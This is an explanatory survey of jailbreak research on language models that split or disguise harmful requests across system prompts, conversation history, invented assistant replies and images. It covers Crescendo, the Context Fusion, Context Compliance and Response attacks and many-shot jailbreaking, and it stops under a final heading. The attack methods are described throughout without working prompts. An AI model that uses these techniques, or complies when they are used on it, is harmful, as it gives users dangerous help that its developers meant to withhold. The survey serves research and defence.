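# Jailbreak attacks that combine several context sources to bypass language model safeguards

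## What a language model reads and how it is trained to refuse

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a language model give help that its safety training should make it refuse. Many early jailbreaks were single messages that users pasted into a chat window, often with an elaborate role-play. A model's input can now also include standing instructions from the company behind the application, earlier turns of the conversation, attached files, web pages and the results of software tools. Each separate origin of text or images in that input is a context source.

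Some jailbreaks combine several context sources. The attacker may split a harmful request across them so that none contains all of it, or use one source to make a request in another look acceptable. A request is explicit if it states the harmful aim in full in one place, and assembled if the model must put several parts of the context together to get the complete request. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* and found that they generally refused explicit requests but were much less likely to refuse the same requests in assembled form. This is partly because of how applications combine the text a model receives and partly because of what developers train models to refuse.

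### One sequence from many sources

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It takes in a sequence of tokens, computes which token is likely to come next, adds one to the sequence and repeats. Anything an application supplies to the model has to go into that sequence.

Suppose a travel company runs an assistant. In the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the input, the company tells the model to help customers with their bookings, be brief and give no visa advice. A customer asks about luggage and gets an answer. She then attaches her itinerary and asks whether she will have time for lunch in Vienna. The application extracts the text of the itinerary and looks up her flight with an airline's tool. The model's input now consists of the system prompt, the luggage question and answer, the new question, the itinerary text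 and the flight data.

The application sends these as a list of messages, each with a role. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists system, user and assistant as the three traditional roles; applications that call tools add a tool role. The model keeps nothing between calls, so each call has to include the history again. The luggage answer is sent back under the assistant role. The customer sees the rendered conversation but, as *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) points out, not this structure.

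A set of formatting rules called a chat template then flattens the list into one sequence. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) describe the usual format in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*. The template puts special tokens at the start and end of each message, and the role's name directly after the opening token. Only the template can insert special tokens. If the customer typed the same characters into her question, the software would convert them into several ordinary text tokens. Model families use different tokens for the same role, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents, but the principle is the same.

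These role markers are the only formal sign of where a piece of text came from, and they are coarse. If the travel application pastes the itinerary into the customer's message, the markers label the whole itinerary as hers, including any lines that a hotel or an airline wrote.

Models also use role markers less strictly than they could. A model could identify the role of a passage by finding the most recent special token and reading the role name after it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested what models do in practice in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical web text in different role markers and trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and found that style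 outweighed the markers, at least in this model. Passages in the style of the model's private reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85% under the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% with markers attributing everything to the user.

Edelman and colleagues found that models often follow text in tool results that impersonates the user. In a simple test with everyday jobs such as managing a calendar, every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out the task in the impersonating text more than 95% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 72.5% of the time. The models tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. The tasks were harmless, so the test measured confusion about where the text came from, not willingness to do harm. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), concludes more generally that current models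 enforce no security boundary between the instructions and the data in a prompt.

### Refusal training

Pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, does not by itself produce a model that reliably turns harmful requests down. Refusal training comes afterwards. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, set out its basic form. Developers pair harmful queries with refusals and harmless queries with helpful answers, then adjust the model to make those responses more probable. The quantity that training minimises is

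total loss = α × (loss on harmful queries) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless queries)

where the loss is large when the model gives the desired response a low probability, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. A high α buys more resistance to jailbreaks at some cost in usefulness. Developers may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones.

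A model trained on such pairs learns to refuse partly on the basis of wording. Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful element from training queries and leave the rest as close to the original as possible. A version of Llama 3 8B without safety training refused 3.6% of the resulting harmless queries. After refusal training with α at 0.2, it refused 71.4%. With α at 1, which leaves no harmless examples in the mix, it refused all of them. When the researchers reworded the harmless queries until they bore little resemblance to the originals, the rate at the lower setting fell, but only to 45.4%. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and here it was more common when the phrasing resembled that of harmful requests in training.

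The opposite error also occurs. In the OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave the company's o3 model two requests for the same technical information about setting off pyrotechnics. The model answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one with blunter wording. This single pair of examples doesn't measure how often the error occurs, but they treat it as typical of refusal training, which they consider effective when the prompt is overtly malicious but brittle when the intent is hidden or depends on context.

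Most published training examples are overtly harmful requests, or at least fit into one prompt. *HarmTransform* (2025), a paper on disguised requests, notes that safety work concentrates on explicitly harmful queries and may overlook indirect ones. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents an open model and its training data. In the fine-tuning mix for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, about 90,000 of the 2.27 million prompts (4%) concern safety. They come from three collections, including WildGuardMix. *WildGuard* (2024) describes the training portion of WildGuardMix as 86,759 items, each a prompt alone or a prompt with a response. The items include both direct requests and adversarial prompts, so the collection covers some disguised requests. The description mentions no attached documents or tool results.

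The reason for this is probably practical. A labeller can judge an explicit request from its text alone. For an assembled request, a developer must first build the surrounding conversation or documents and then decide whether the combination is harmful, and the same request can be split up in many ways. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the leading companies' private training sets go beyond single prompts.

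OpenAI responded to this brittleness by shifting the emphasis from the request to the response. Yuan and colleagues call this safe-completion training, and the company used it for GPT-5 in August 2025. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product. An answer that clearly violates the policy gets a reward of zero, even if the question looked innocent. In a controlled comparison on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, the method improved safety on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses and left it about the same on malicious ones. It should also help with requests assembled from several sources, since the dangerous part of the answer is the same however the request arrived. However, the evaluation sorted prompts by apparent intent, not by how many sources they drew on, so it does not show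 whether the method helps in those cases.

### Why safety training fails: the 2023 account

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), the most influential explanation of jailbreaks, predates all of these models. It proposes two ways in which safety training fails.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" describes one cause of failure as competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. For example, if the model follows a harmless instruction to open its reply agreeably, it is then unlikely to refuse, because ordinary text seldom goes from eager agreement to refusal.

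The other is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining is much broader than safety training, so a model acquires abilities that its refusals do not cover. Wei and colleagues illustrated this with Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64 but was less likely to refuse a harmful request written in it. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo did not have this weakness because it mostly failed to understand the request.

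Attack success rate is the share of attempts that a judge, either a person or a model, counts as having produced the harmful help the attacker wanted. Wei and colleagues judged responses by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, regardless of accuracy. Fu and colleagues used a model that scored responses from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5. Xue and colleagues searched for stock refusal phrases, a cruder method that can count a useless answer as a success. Rates from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

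Wei and colleagues sent GPT-4 32 harmful requests, and it complied with 3% of them when they were unaltered. Three simple techniques, one of them Base64 encoding, raised compliance to 22%, 25% and 34% when used separately, and to 56% when combined. A larger combination reached 94% on GPT-4 and 81% on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. A jailbreak that combines simpler techniques is called a composite attack. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but it also refused a harmless control question in the same format. For each harmful request, at least one other technique worked on Claude v1.3.

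Those models are long obsolete, and the percentages are only of historical interest. The explanation has held up better, although Wei and colleagues proposed it as a hypothesis and could confirm it only indirectly, because they had no access to the companies' training data. They also considered only attackers who used the chat interface and could not change the system prompt or the message history. Mismatched generalisation still applies naturally to attacks outside those limits. For example, developers train models to combine facts from a long document with a question at the end, and refusal training on single prompts may not cover requests that rely on this ability. Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not fix this by itself, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

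### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Jailbreaks and prompt injections have different attackers and victims, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the restrictions that the developer put on the model. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf, which usually harms that user. For example, a hotel could use prompt injection by hiding a line in its booking confirmation that tells a travel assistant to praise the hotel's restaurant. A customer who doctored her own itinerary to get help that the model should refuse would be attempting a jailbreak, even though the suspicious text is in a travel document in both cases.

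The software developer Simon Willison (2024) has argued for keeping the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" apart. His definition of prompt injection requires an application to join trusted and untrusted text. It counts the user's own input as untrusted, so it is somewhat broader than the definition used here. Ye and colleagues accept an overlap between the terms. They classify a user's imitation of the system prompt or the model's earlier replies as jailbreaking by means of prompt injection. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) note in *IH-BENCHMARK* that both can be analysed as failures to rank sources correctly.

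A model that ignores instructions inside documents protects the customer from the hotel. This defence is weaker when the customer is the attacker, because she has the authority to ask the model openly to act on what the document contains.

### Refusals and safety classifiers

Refusal training changes the model itself. Many companies also run safety classifiers, which flag or block harmful exchanges. These classifiers are either separate models or detectors on the main model's internal signals. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, recommends screening the input, the model's reasoning and the output, so that one check can catch what another misses.

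It can be hard to tell from outside which layer stopped a request. A test of a commercial service may measure the model and its classifiers together, while a test of an open model running alone measures only the model's refusals. Classifiers also miss some requests. Wei and colleagues pointed out that a filter unable to decode Base64 could not flag a request written in it. By the same reasoning, a filter that checks only the user's latest message cannot detect a request that is split between the message and an attachment.

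### Three ways of combining sources

An attacker can split a harmful request into fragments, none of which states the whole. Fu and colleagues place the fragments in a long context and end with a neutral question, which the model can answer only by reconstructing the aim. A useful model needs to be able to combine information this way, because people constantly make harmless requests that depend on context. For example, "Book the second hotel on the list" is complete only with the list.

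An attacker can also leave the request in one piece and use another source to make it seem legitimate. A document may appear to establish a professional purpose, or a system prompt may give the model a persona for which the request would be normal. Timm and colleagues similarly distinguish techniques that carry the harmful request from those that only support it, and they list the system prompt, message history and tool results among the layers an attacker can manipulate. The layers within reach depend on the attacker's access. For example, a developer who builds on the model directly can change the system prompt, but someone using a company's ordinary chat window cannot.

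Finally, an attacker who controls the list of messages can add turns that never took place, such as a reply in which the assistant agrees to help. Timm and colleagues include such invented exchanges among their supporting techniques. The chat template puts a genuine assistant marker around the invented reply, so the attacker does not need to forge one. Nothing else in the sequence shows that the model never produced the reply.

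## Harmful requests built up over a conversation: the Context Fusion Attack

Earlier turns are the easiest extra context source for an attacker to use, because anyone with an ordinary chat window can add to them and the model itself writes half of the text. *Multi-Turn Context Jailbreak Attack on Large Language Models From First Principles* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents the Context Fusion Attack, which exploits these turns. Other attacks had already worked through conversation, but this paper was early in stating explicitly that the history can contain the harmful meaning, so the last message doesn't have to.

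The attack has three stages, and a language model carries out most of them. It first finds the terms that make a request harmful, leaving out any that sound bad but add nothing to the meaning. It then writes ordinary-looking questions around those terms, which the target model answers. Finally, it rewrites the original request as a question that depends on the conversation, replacing the harmful terms with references to earlier turns. Sun and colleagues compare the method to malicious software that loads its harmful part only when it runs, so that a scan of the stored file finds nothing.

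### A threshold model of refusal

Sun and colleagues treat refusal as a threshold. Every input has a toxicity V, and the model refuses if V is greater than a threshold τ. The attacker wants a conversation for which

V(last turn) < τ < V(original request)

V(history + last turn) ≈ V(original request)

Suppose that a model refuses requests with a toxicity above a threshold of 0.5, and that the original request has a toxicity of 0.9. If the attacker asks outright, the model refuses. The attacker instead builds a conversation whose last turn has a toxicity of only 0.3 by itself, so the model answers. The whole conversation still has a toxicity of 0.9 because it asks for the same thing. These numbers are invented, and Sun and colleagues did not measure toxicity or thresholds in any model.

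They also assume that the threshold is higher in a conversation than for a single prompt, because developers have little safety training data with long conversations. If the threshold rose to 0.6, a last turn that scores 0.55 would get through in a conversation but not on its own. The example above works without this assumption, since 0.3 is below both thresholds.

This account does not explain why the language model fails to judge the conversation as a whole. The model receives the full history, so its input has a toxicity of 0.9, not 0.3, and by the rule above it should refuse. It must also understand the whole to some extent, or it could not give the attacker a relevant answer. The rule fits a filter that checks only the newest message, and many safety classifiers work roughly that way. According to *SpecGuard* (2026), they have traditionally judged one message at a time, and even those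 that receive the full history ignore the order of the turns.

### The 2024 tests

Sun and colleagues took harmful requests from three public datasets, AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench, which contain 720 in total. They attacked six models and compared their method with PAIR, Chain of Utterances and Chain of Attack, which also rely on repeated interaction. To save time, they ran Chain of Attack on only a fifth of the requests.

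Two sets of judges scored five of the models. The first combined the model-based judges from two rival papers, Chain of Utterances and Chain of Attack, and counted the successes on which they agreed. The second was a pair of safety classifiers, Llama Guard and Beaver-Dam-7B. The table gives average attack success rates in per cent, with the first set's results before the slash and the second's after it.

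| Model | Direct request | Best rival attack | Context Fusion Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4 / 2 | 8 / 3 | 21 / 20 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 26 / 15 | 49 / 30 | 40 / 33 |
| ChatGLM4 9B | 14 / 6 | 53 / 34 | 81 / 53 |
| Qwen2 7B | 46 / 20 | 78 / 47 | 83 / 57 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4 / 2 | 78 / 56 | 71 / 68 |
| GPT-4 (web, scored by hand) | 0 | 40 | 90 |

Llama 3 was the most resistant model. The Context Fusion Attack succeeded against it 21% of the time, well ahead of any rival attack. On Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Chain of Utterances had the higher success rate under the rival papers' judges, but the Context Fusion Attack had the higher rate under the safety classifiers.

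Sun and colleagues attribute the weak result on Vicuna to the model's trouble with long inputs, which made it repeat itself or produce incoherent text. This resembles the failure of Base64 attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, since an attack can work only if the model is capable enough to follow it.

The 90% success rate on GPT-4 is the most striking result, but also the least reliable. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-4 by hand through its web interface, using a subset of requests, and do not say how large it was. All the GPT-4 success rates are multiples of 10%, which would fit a sample as small as ten. They suggest that the attack did well because the web service filtered for keywords, which their method removes. That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

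### Why the model's own replies matter

Two slightly older attacks provide better evidence on why models miss the harm in a whole conversation. In the Contextual Interaction Attack of February 2024, a second language model writes a few harmless preliminary questions that lead towards the harmful one. *Leveraging the Context Through Multi-Round Interactions for Jailbreaking Attacks* (Cheng, Georgopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested the attack on 50 requests, using two preliminary questions for each. Human judges counted 86% of the attacks on GPT-4 as successful, but only 12% of those on Claude 2.

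Cheng and colleagues then varied the conversation, using 15 harmful requests and Llama 2 13B. The attack succeeded 87.6% of the time when they asked the questions one by one, and 40.0% when they put the same questions and the final request into a single message. With preliminary questions on unrelated subjects, it succeeded at most 13.3% of the time. Copying the relevant questions and the model's answers into one message worked as well as the real conversation, so the number of turns seems to matter less than having the answers in the input. With only 15 requests, the exact percentages don't mean much, but the differences are large.

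Two months later, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), all at Microsoft, introduced Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. This attack relies even more on the model's replies. The attacker starts with a general question and escalates in small steps, each referring to what the model has just written. The researchers suggest that this exploits a model's tendency to continue patterns and to give weight to recent text, especially its own.

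They examined the mechanism on Llama 2 70B with a mild task, getting the model to write a paragraph containing a swear word over three turns. They estimated compliance from the probability that the reply would open with "Sure" instead of "I", which usually began a refusal. Compliance was 99.9% with all three turns and 17.3% without the first. It fell below 1% when they kept the history but had the last turn name the subject instead of referring back to the previous answer.

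The last result comes from one task on one old model, but it suggests that the model does not judge the conversation as a whole. The two versions had the same history and made the same request, differing only in the wording of the final turn. The result is consistent with the evidence from Xue and colleagues that refusal training makes models react to phrasing.

Russinovich and colleagues also compared the two attacks on 50 requests. Crescendo succeeded in 56.2% of attempts on GPT-4, and the Contextual Interaction Attack in 35.6%. Counting a request as successful if at least one of ten attempts works raises the rates to 98% and 82%, a larger change than the difference between the two attacks.

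### Matching the conversation to the request

Researchers then chose the type of conversation more deliberately. In *ICON*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (January 2026) proposed that a model refuses less readily when a harmful request fits naturally into the conversation. They think the model learns during pretraining to associate certain kinds of request with the kinds of text they often appear in, and then puts coherence and helpfulness ahead of caution.

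In a pilot study, Lin and colleagues placed 50 harmful requests from five categories in each of five types of context, including scientific research, fiction and problem solving, and sent all 250 combinations to Claude Sonnet 4.5. No type of context worked best for every category. The context most effective for requests about physical harm was the least effective for disinformation. The researchers rescaled the scores within each category, so the published scores show which context did best but not how often the model complied.

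The full attack picks a context type to suit the request and builds a three-turn conversation in an authoritative style, such as an academic paper's. If the model refuses or answers vaguely, ICON revises the final request up to three times, then switches to another context type. On 200 requests, its success rate averaged 97.1% across eight models, including 97.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 96.5% on GPT-5.1 and 92.5% on Gemini 3 Pro.

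Those rates rely on a lenient threshold, counting an answer as a success if the judge scored its harmfulness at 0.25 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Matching the context also contributed less than one would expect from the paper's main idea. On Gemini 3 Pro, choosing the context at random reduced the success rate from 92.5% to 86.0%, whereas removing the repeated revisions reduced it to 56.0%. Matching did improve the quality of the harmful answers, whose average score fell from 67.3 to 59.4 out of 100 without it.

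The result for Crescendo, which Lin and colleagues included for comparison, is perhaps more worrying. It averaged 90.4% on the same eight models, 21 months after its publication. Input safety classifiers did not reliably catch ICON either. Llama Guard 4 flagged 9.0% of its prompts, and WildGuard flagged 42.5%.

### Which turns do the work

When a long conversation ends in a harmful answer, it is not obvious which turns were responsible. This credit assignment problem matters when training a model on such conversations, because the training has to reward or penalise particular turns. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied the problem by deleting one earlier turn and its reply from a finished attack, then having the target model answer the same final message again. In successful attacks, deleting a turn made the answer safe in 47.1% of cases. In failed attacks, it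 made the answer harmful in only 5.9%. A model's replies vary from one run to the next, so chance probably explains some of these changes.

A turn's effect also depended on its position and on the model. Openly harmful messages tended to derail an attack if they came early, while successful attacks usually opened with messages that a classifier rated as safe. Attacks on Qwen2.5 7B could recover from an early refusal, but those on gpt-oss-20b rarely did. He and colleagues used these findings to train an attacking model, crediting each turn according to its contribution to the outcome. The attacker succeeded on 87.1% of requests across three open models, compared with 70.0% for the strongest earlier method, which credited every turn equally.

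Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, deleted turns from the beginning instead. They reran only the last few of the attacker's messages in a new conversation, where the model wrote fresh replies, and looked for the shortest sequence that worked as well as the original. On average, about half of the messages were enough (51% for 111 successful five-turn attacks on Llama 3.3 70B). This may be a slight underestimate, because they tried several lengths and counted the shortest that worked, so one lucky reply could make an attack seem to need fewer messages than it does. They also stress that an attacker may need the early turns to discover what to ask later, even if the attack works without them when replayed.

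*PsychJail* (2026), a study of multi-turn persuasion, appears to conflict with this. In its tests on four models, the opening turn largely determined whether the model complied. Storytelling and appeals to logic were the most effective forms of persuasion on all four, although each also had its own weaknesses. The results may be compatible, because a shortened conversation also has an opening turn, which is a later turn of the original.

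### How the history changes the answer

These experiments leave open whether the history causes the failure or just accompanies it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, tested this by keeping the final message fixed and changing only what came before. Compliance fell substantially when they shuffled the earlier turns, although the content was the same. It also fell when they cut the history short or inserted a refusal, and a refusal late in the conversation had more effect than one in the middle. The history clearly affected the model's answers, but it made the model more likely to comply when it should have made it less likely.

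Li and colleagues call this state-dependent safety, meaning that whether a model refuses depends on the state the conversation has left it in as well as on the latest message. Their attack gives the model a professional role, softens the wording of the request and continues for up to seven turns. It also replaces refusals in the history with harmless replies that the model never wrote. It succeeded on 94.5% of 50 requests to GPT-4o and 74.0% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models.

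The accumulated history explained only part of the attack's success. On Llama 3 8B, the full attack succeeded on 94.0% of requests from another dataset. Removing the history lowered the success rate by 25.5%, more than removing any other component, but the attack still worked roughly 70% of the time. The role and the softened wording evidently accounted for much of its success.

The researchers also measured activations in Llama 3 8B along the refusal direction, a pattern that earlier work had found to be strong when a model is about to refuse. In the final layer, its strength was 2.35 for a direct harmful request, but it dropped to 0.13 after the first turn of their attack and to about zero by the third. Nearly all of the drop came at the first turn, which agrees with *PsychJail*. By this measure, the conversation barely activated the refusal direction, even as the model inferred the attacker's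 goal. Li and colleagues point out that harmless technical discussions and creative writing also produce a weak signal, so a monitor could not identify the attack from that alone.

### Newer models and training on conversations

Recent models resist these attacks better, at least under strict scoring. Wei, Lee and Erichson ran two existing five-turn attacks on 159 requests in October 2026 and counted only answers that received the judge's top score. The more effective attack, X-Teaming, succeeded on 80.5% of requests to Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, but on 46.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 23.9% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 13.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Lin and colleagues had measured a 90.5% success rate for X-Teaming on GPT-5.1, but they used lenient scoring, so their result can't be compared with these.

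When an attack failed, Wei, Lee and Erichson returned to its most promising point, removed earlier messages that were no longer needed and continued for up to five more turns. This raised the success rate to 33.9% on GPT-5.6 Luna and 63.5% on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Continuing from the full failed conversation worked less well, probably in part because it contained the turns that had diverted the attack from its goal.

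Protection against single prompts does not carry over reliably to conversations. Circuit breakers, for example, are a training method that disrupts a model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful text. According to *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), earlier tests found that the method cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8%. Automated Crescendo attacks on a model with the same protection still succeeded 54.2% of the time, although the automated judge that scored them made some mistakes.

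Training on conversations does help, as He and colleagues found. They took successful attacks, rewrote the model's replies at the turns that had contributed to them, and trained Qwen2.5 7B to prefer the safer versions. The success rate of their own attack fell from 87.8% to 9.4%, and that of ActorAttack, a different method, from 47.2% to 15.7%. With only the examples from the final, harmful step, their own attack succeeded 10.1% of the time, so most of the benefit came from teaching the model to respond safely at the end of a conversation. The improvement supports Sun and colleagues' view that a shortage of such training data is part of the problem. The trained model did about as well as before on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning, but those tests don't measure whether it had begun to refuse harmless conversations that resemble attacks.

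## Invented conversation history: the Context Compliance Attack

An attacker who builds up a conversation turn by turn needs the model to answer each time, and a refusal can spoil the attempt. An attacker using the model's programming interface (API) can often avoid this by writing the model's replies too. Russinovich and Salem (2025) introduced the Context Compliance Attack, which needs only one short false reply, in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*. Both had worked on Crescendo, which relies on the model's real replies.

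### Who writes the history

The model does not store the conversation history, and many providers leave that to the caller. According to Russinovich and Salem, they do so because it is efficient and scales well.

Providers usually accept whatever conversation history they receive. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* illustrates this with a knock-knock joke. The developer writes the user's opening, the assistant's "Who's there?" and the user's next line, and sends all three together. The model then continues the joke as if it had written the assistant's line itself. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* says that earlier assistant messages don't have to come from Claude.

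Developers have good reasons to supply or edit conversation history. They may write a few model replies as examples of the style they need, shorten a long conversation, or continue one that began with another company's model. But nothing in the input marks these replies as invented. OpenAI's reference page for stored conversations, *Create a conversation*, describes assistant messages as "presumed to have been generated by the model".

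### The attack and its results

In the Context Compliance Attack, the false history makes the assistant appear to have already discussed a sensitive subject and offered to provide the harmful material. The attacker can then accept the offer with a simple yes, so the harmful part of the request is in words attributed to the assistant. The attack takes a single call to the target model and doesn't need a second model to write or refine prompts.

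Russinovich and Salem tested the attack on 18 models with 11 tasks, ranging from a recipe for the poison ricin to a profane rant about inflation. They tried each task five times, counted it as a success if any attempt worked, and checked the outputs by hand. The two versions of Llama 2 resisted on every task, but every other model produced restricted content on several. Most of the tasks that succeeded did so on the first attempt. Explicit sexual content was the hardest to obtain.

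Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025), the accompanying blog post, gives results for 20 models on ten of the tasks. Eight models completed all ten, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed nine, and every model except Llama 2 completed at least six. A few results differ between the post and the paper. For example, the post lists the explosives task as a success on OpenAI's o1, but the paper lists it as a failure.

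Neither version reports how the models answered the same requests without the false history. Many models might do some of the tasks if asked directly, such as writing a story in which one man cuts another in a fight. The study therefore shows that the attack can work on a wide range of models, but not how much the invented reply adds. The models all date from early 2025 or before, so the results do not describe current ones.

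### Counting any success in five attempts

The scoring also makes the attack look more reliable than a single attempt would. If each attempt has a probability p of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is

1 − (1 − p)⁵

A 20% chance per attempt therefore becomes 67% over five attempts, and a 50% chance becomes 97%.

Repeating an attempt helps less in practice, because some requests are much harder than others. An average success rate of 20% could mean that one task in five always works and the other four never do, in which case repetition would add nothing. In *Visual Contextual Attack* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), an attack that adds images to a false history succeeded on 50% of 50 requests to GPT-4o with one attempt each, and on 76% with up to five. If each attempt had independently had a 50% chance of success, the rate with up to five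 would have been 97%.

Counting a task as a success if any attempt works is a reasonable way to measure whether a persistent attacker will get an answer, since nothing stops the attacker from trying again. However, it overstates how often a single attempt works. The inflation may be modest here because many tasks succeeded on the first attempt, but Russinovich and Salem do not give the success rate per attempt.

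### Planting an answer instead of an offer

*Response Attack* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2025) goes further and plants an answer that is already mildly harmful. A second model without safety training softens the wording of a harmful request and replies to the softened version. The attacker presents this exchange as earlier turns in the conversation, then asks the target model to go beyond what it has supposedly said. The researchers compare this to priming in psychology, where something a person has just seen influences a later response.

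They tested eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and counted as successes only answers that received the judge's top harmfulness score. With up to three attempts per request, the attack succeeded on an average of 94.8% of requests. When the planted reply was only an outline and the target model had to supply the details, the rate was 89.1%.

Miao, Li and colleagues also tested variations of the attack with one attempt per request, which gives a better idea of what the false history contributes.

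| Version of the attack | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 79% |
| Same text in one user message, without role labels | 74.8% |
| Original request in place of the softened one | 57.2% |
| Softened request alone, with no planted answer or follow-up | 48.5% |
| Agreeing sentence in place of the planted answer | 40.5% |

The planted answer and the follow-up together added about 30 percentage points to the success rate. But the softened request succeeded almost half the time with no history, so its wording accounts for much of the attack's success. On GPT-4.1, restoring the original wording reduced the success rate from 78.5% to 20.0%, even though the false history still contained a harmful answer.

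A sentence agreeing to help was a poor substitute for a planted answer, but the experiment didn't directly test the Context Compliance Attack. The attack's false reply is also mostly a show of willingness, but unlike the agreeing sentence, it says something about the subject and offers specific material.

The single-message result matters most for defence. Attributing the planted answer to the assistant changed the result by only about four points. Cheng and colleagues had similarly found that real conversations worked equally well when copied into one message. The model seems to respond much more to the content of the earlier answer than to the claim that the model wrote it.

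### Inventing the system prompt as well

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Injection Attack*, combined invented turns with an invented system prompt. In the first of two versions, they put the start of a compliant answer into the history and asked the model to continue it. In the second, they had the model work through a word-replacement exercise before answering, because they found that models gave a harmful answer a higher probability when it came later than when it directly followed the request.

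The effect of the false system prompt varied greatly between models. In a single attempt, the first version succeeded on 57.1% of requests to Llama 3 8B with the false system prompt and 1.0% without it. On Gemma 2 9B, removing the prompt made little difference (90.6% with it and 86.9% without). Gemma 2 has no separate system role, so the researchers had put the false system prompt in the user's message.

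They also found that the second version worked on 46.7% of requests to Llama 2 7B, one of the models that had completely resisted the Context Compliance Attack, so Llama 2 does not resist invented history in general. With ten attempts per request, the best success rates were 82% on GPT-4o and 89% on Llama 3.1 8B.

These rates depend heavily on the judge. Llama Guard 2 classified 52.8% of single attempts on GPT-4o with the second version as successful, while its successor, Llama Guard 3, classified 73.9% as successful.

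### Hundreds of invented exchanges

Many-shot jailbreaking is an older method that uses a large number of invented exchanges. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues filled the input with exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful questions, then put the real question at the end. The attack had become practical because context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million during 2023. Five exchanges had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. For requests about subjects such as weapons and disinformation, the success rate was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens.

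The improvement followed a power law. If n is the number of invented exchanges, then on average

−log P(harmful answer) = C × n^(−α) + K

C sets the starting level, α determines how quickly the examples take effect, and K is a floor the curve approaches. The left-hand side gets smaller as the harmful answer becomes more probable.

If α is 0.5 and K is zero, multiplying the number of exchanges by four halves the left-hand side. A harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 after four exchanges would then have a probability of 1 in 100 after 16, 1 in 10 after 64 and almost 1 in 3 after 256. These numbers are hypothetical, but they illustrate why a test with a few examples can miss the danger.

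Standard safety training made a harmful answer less likely at the start but did not reduce α. In the illustration, doubling C would force the attacker to use four times as many exchanges, which is an obstacle only if they no longer fit in the context window. Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve when models learned harmless tasks from examples. They suspect that the attack uses this general ability to learn from examples, and that removing it without making the model less useful would be difficult. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from the examples and so needed fewer.

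One comparison kept the final questions on deception and varied the subject of the invented exchanges that served as examples. Examples only about discrimination did not work, but examples from every category except deception worked as well as examples about deception. An attacker therefore doesn't need answers on the subject of the real question, as long as the examples are varied.

Newer models resist the basic version much better. In tests by Miao, Li and colleagues, it succeeded on an average of 6.7% of requests, and on none with GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 128 invented exchanges for most models and 16 for the two Llama 3 models, so their results do not rule out success with much longer inputs.

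### Adding images to the false history

The Visual Contextual Attack extends the method to models that can read images. The attacker puts part of the request's meaning in a picture and adds three rounds of invented conversation about the picture, at least one of which contains harmful content. The final question can then refer to something in the picture without naming it. In some versions, the attacker also generates a second picture to support the false conversation.

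On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded within five attempts on 85.0% of requests from a standard set. An earlier method that paired harmful requests with related images reached 22.2%. To measure the effect of the invented conversation, Miao, Ding and colleagues removed it and kept only the final prompt. The success rate with one attempt fell from 50% to 36%. It was 42% with two invented rounds and 54% with four.

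This comparison used only 50 requests, so the fall from 50% to 36% is a difference of seven requests and could be partly due to chance. Response Attack also reports a change in the same direction and a substantial success rate without any false history.

### Keeping the history on the server

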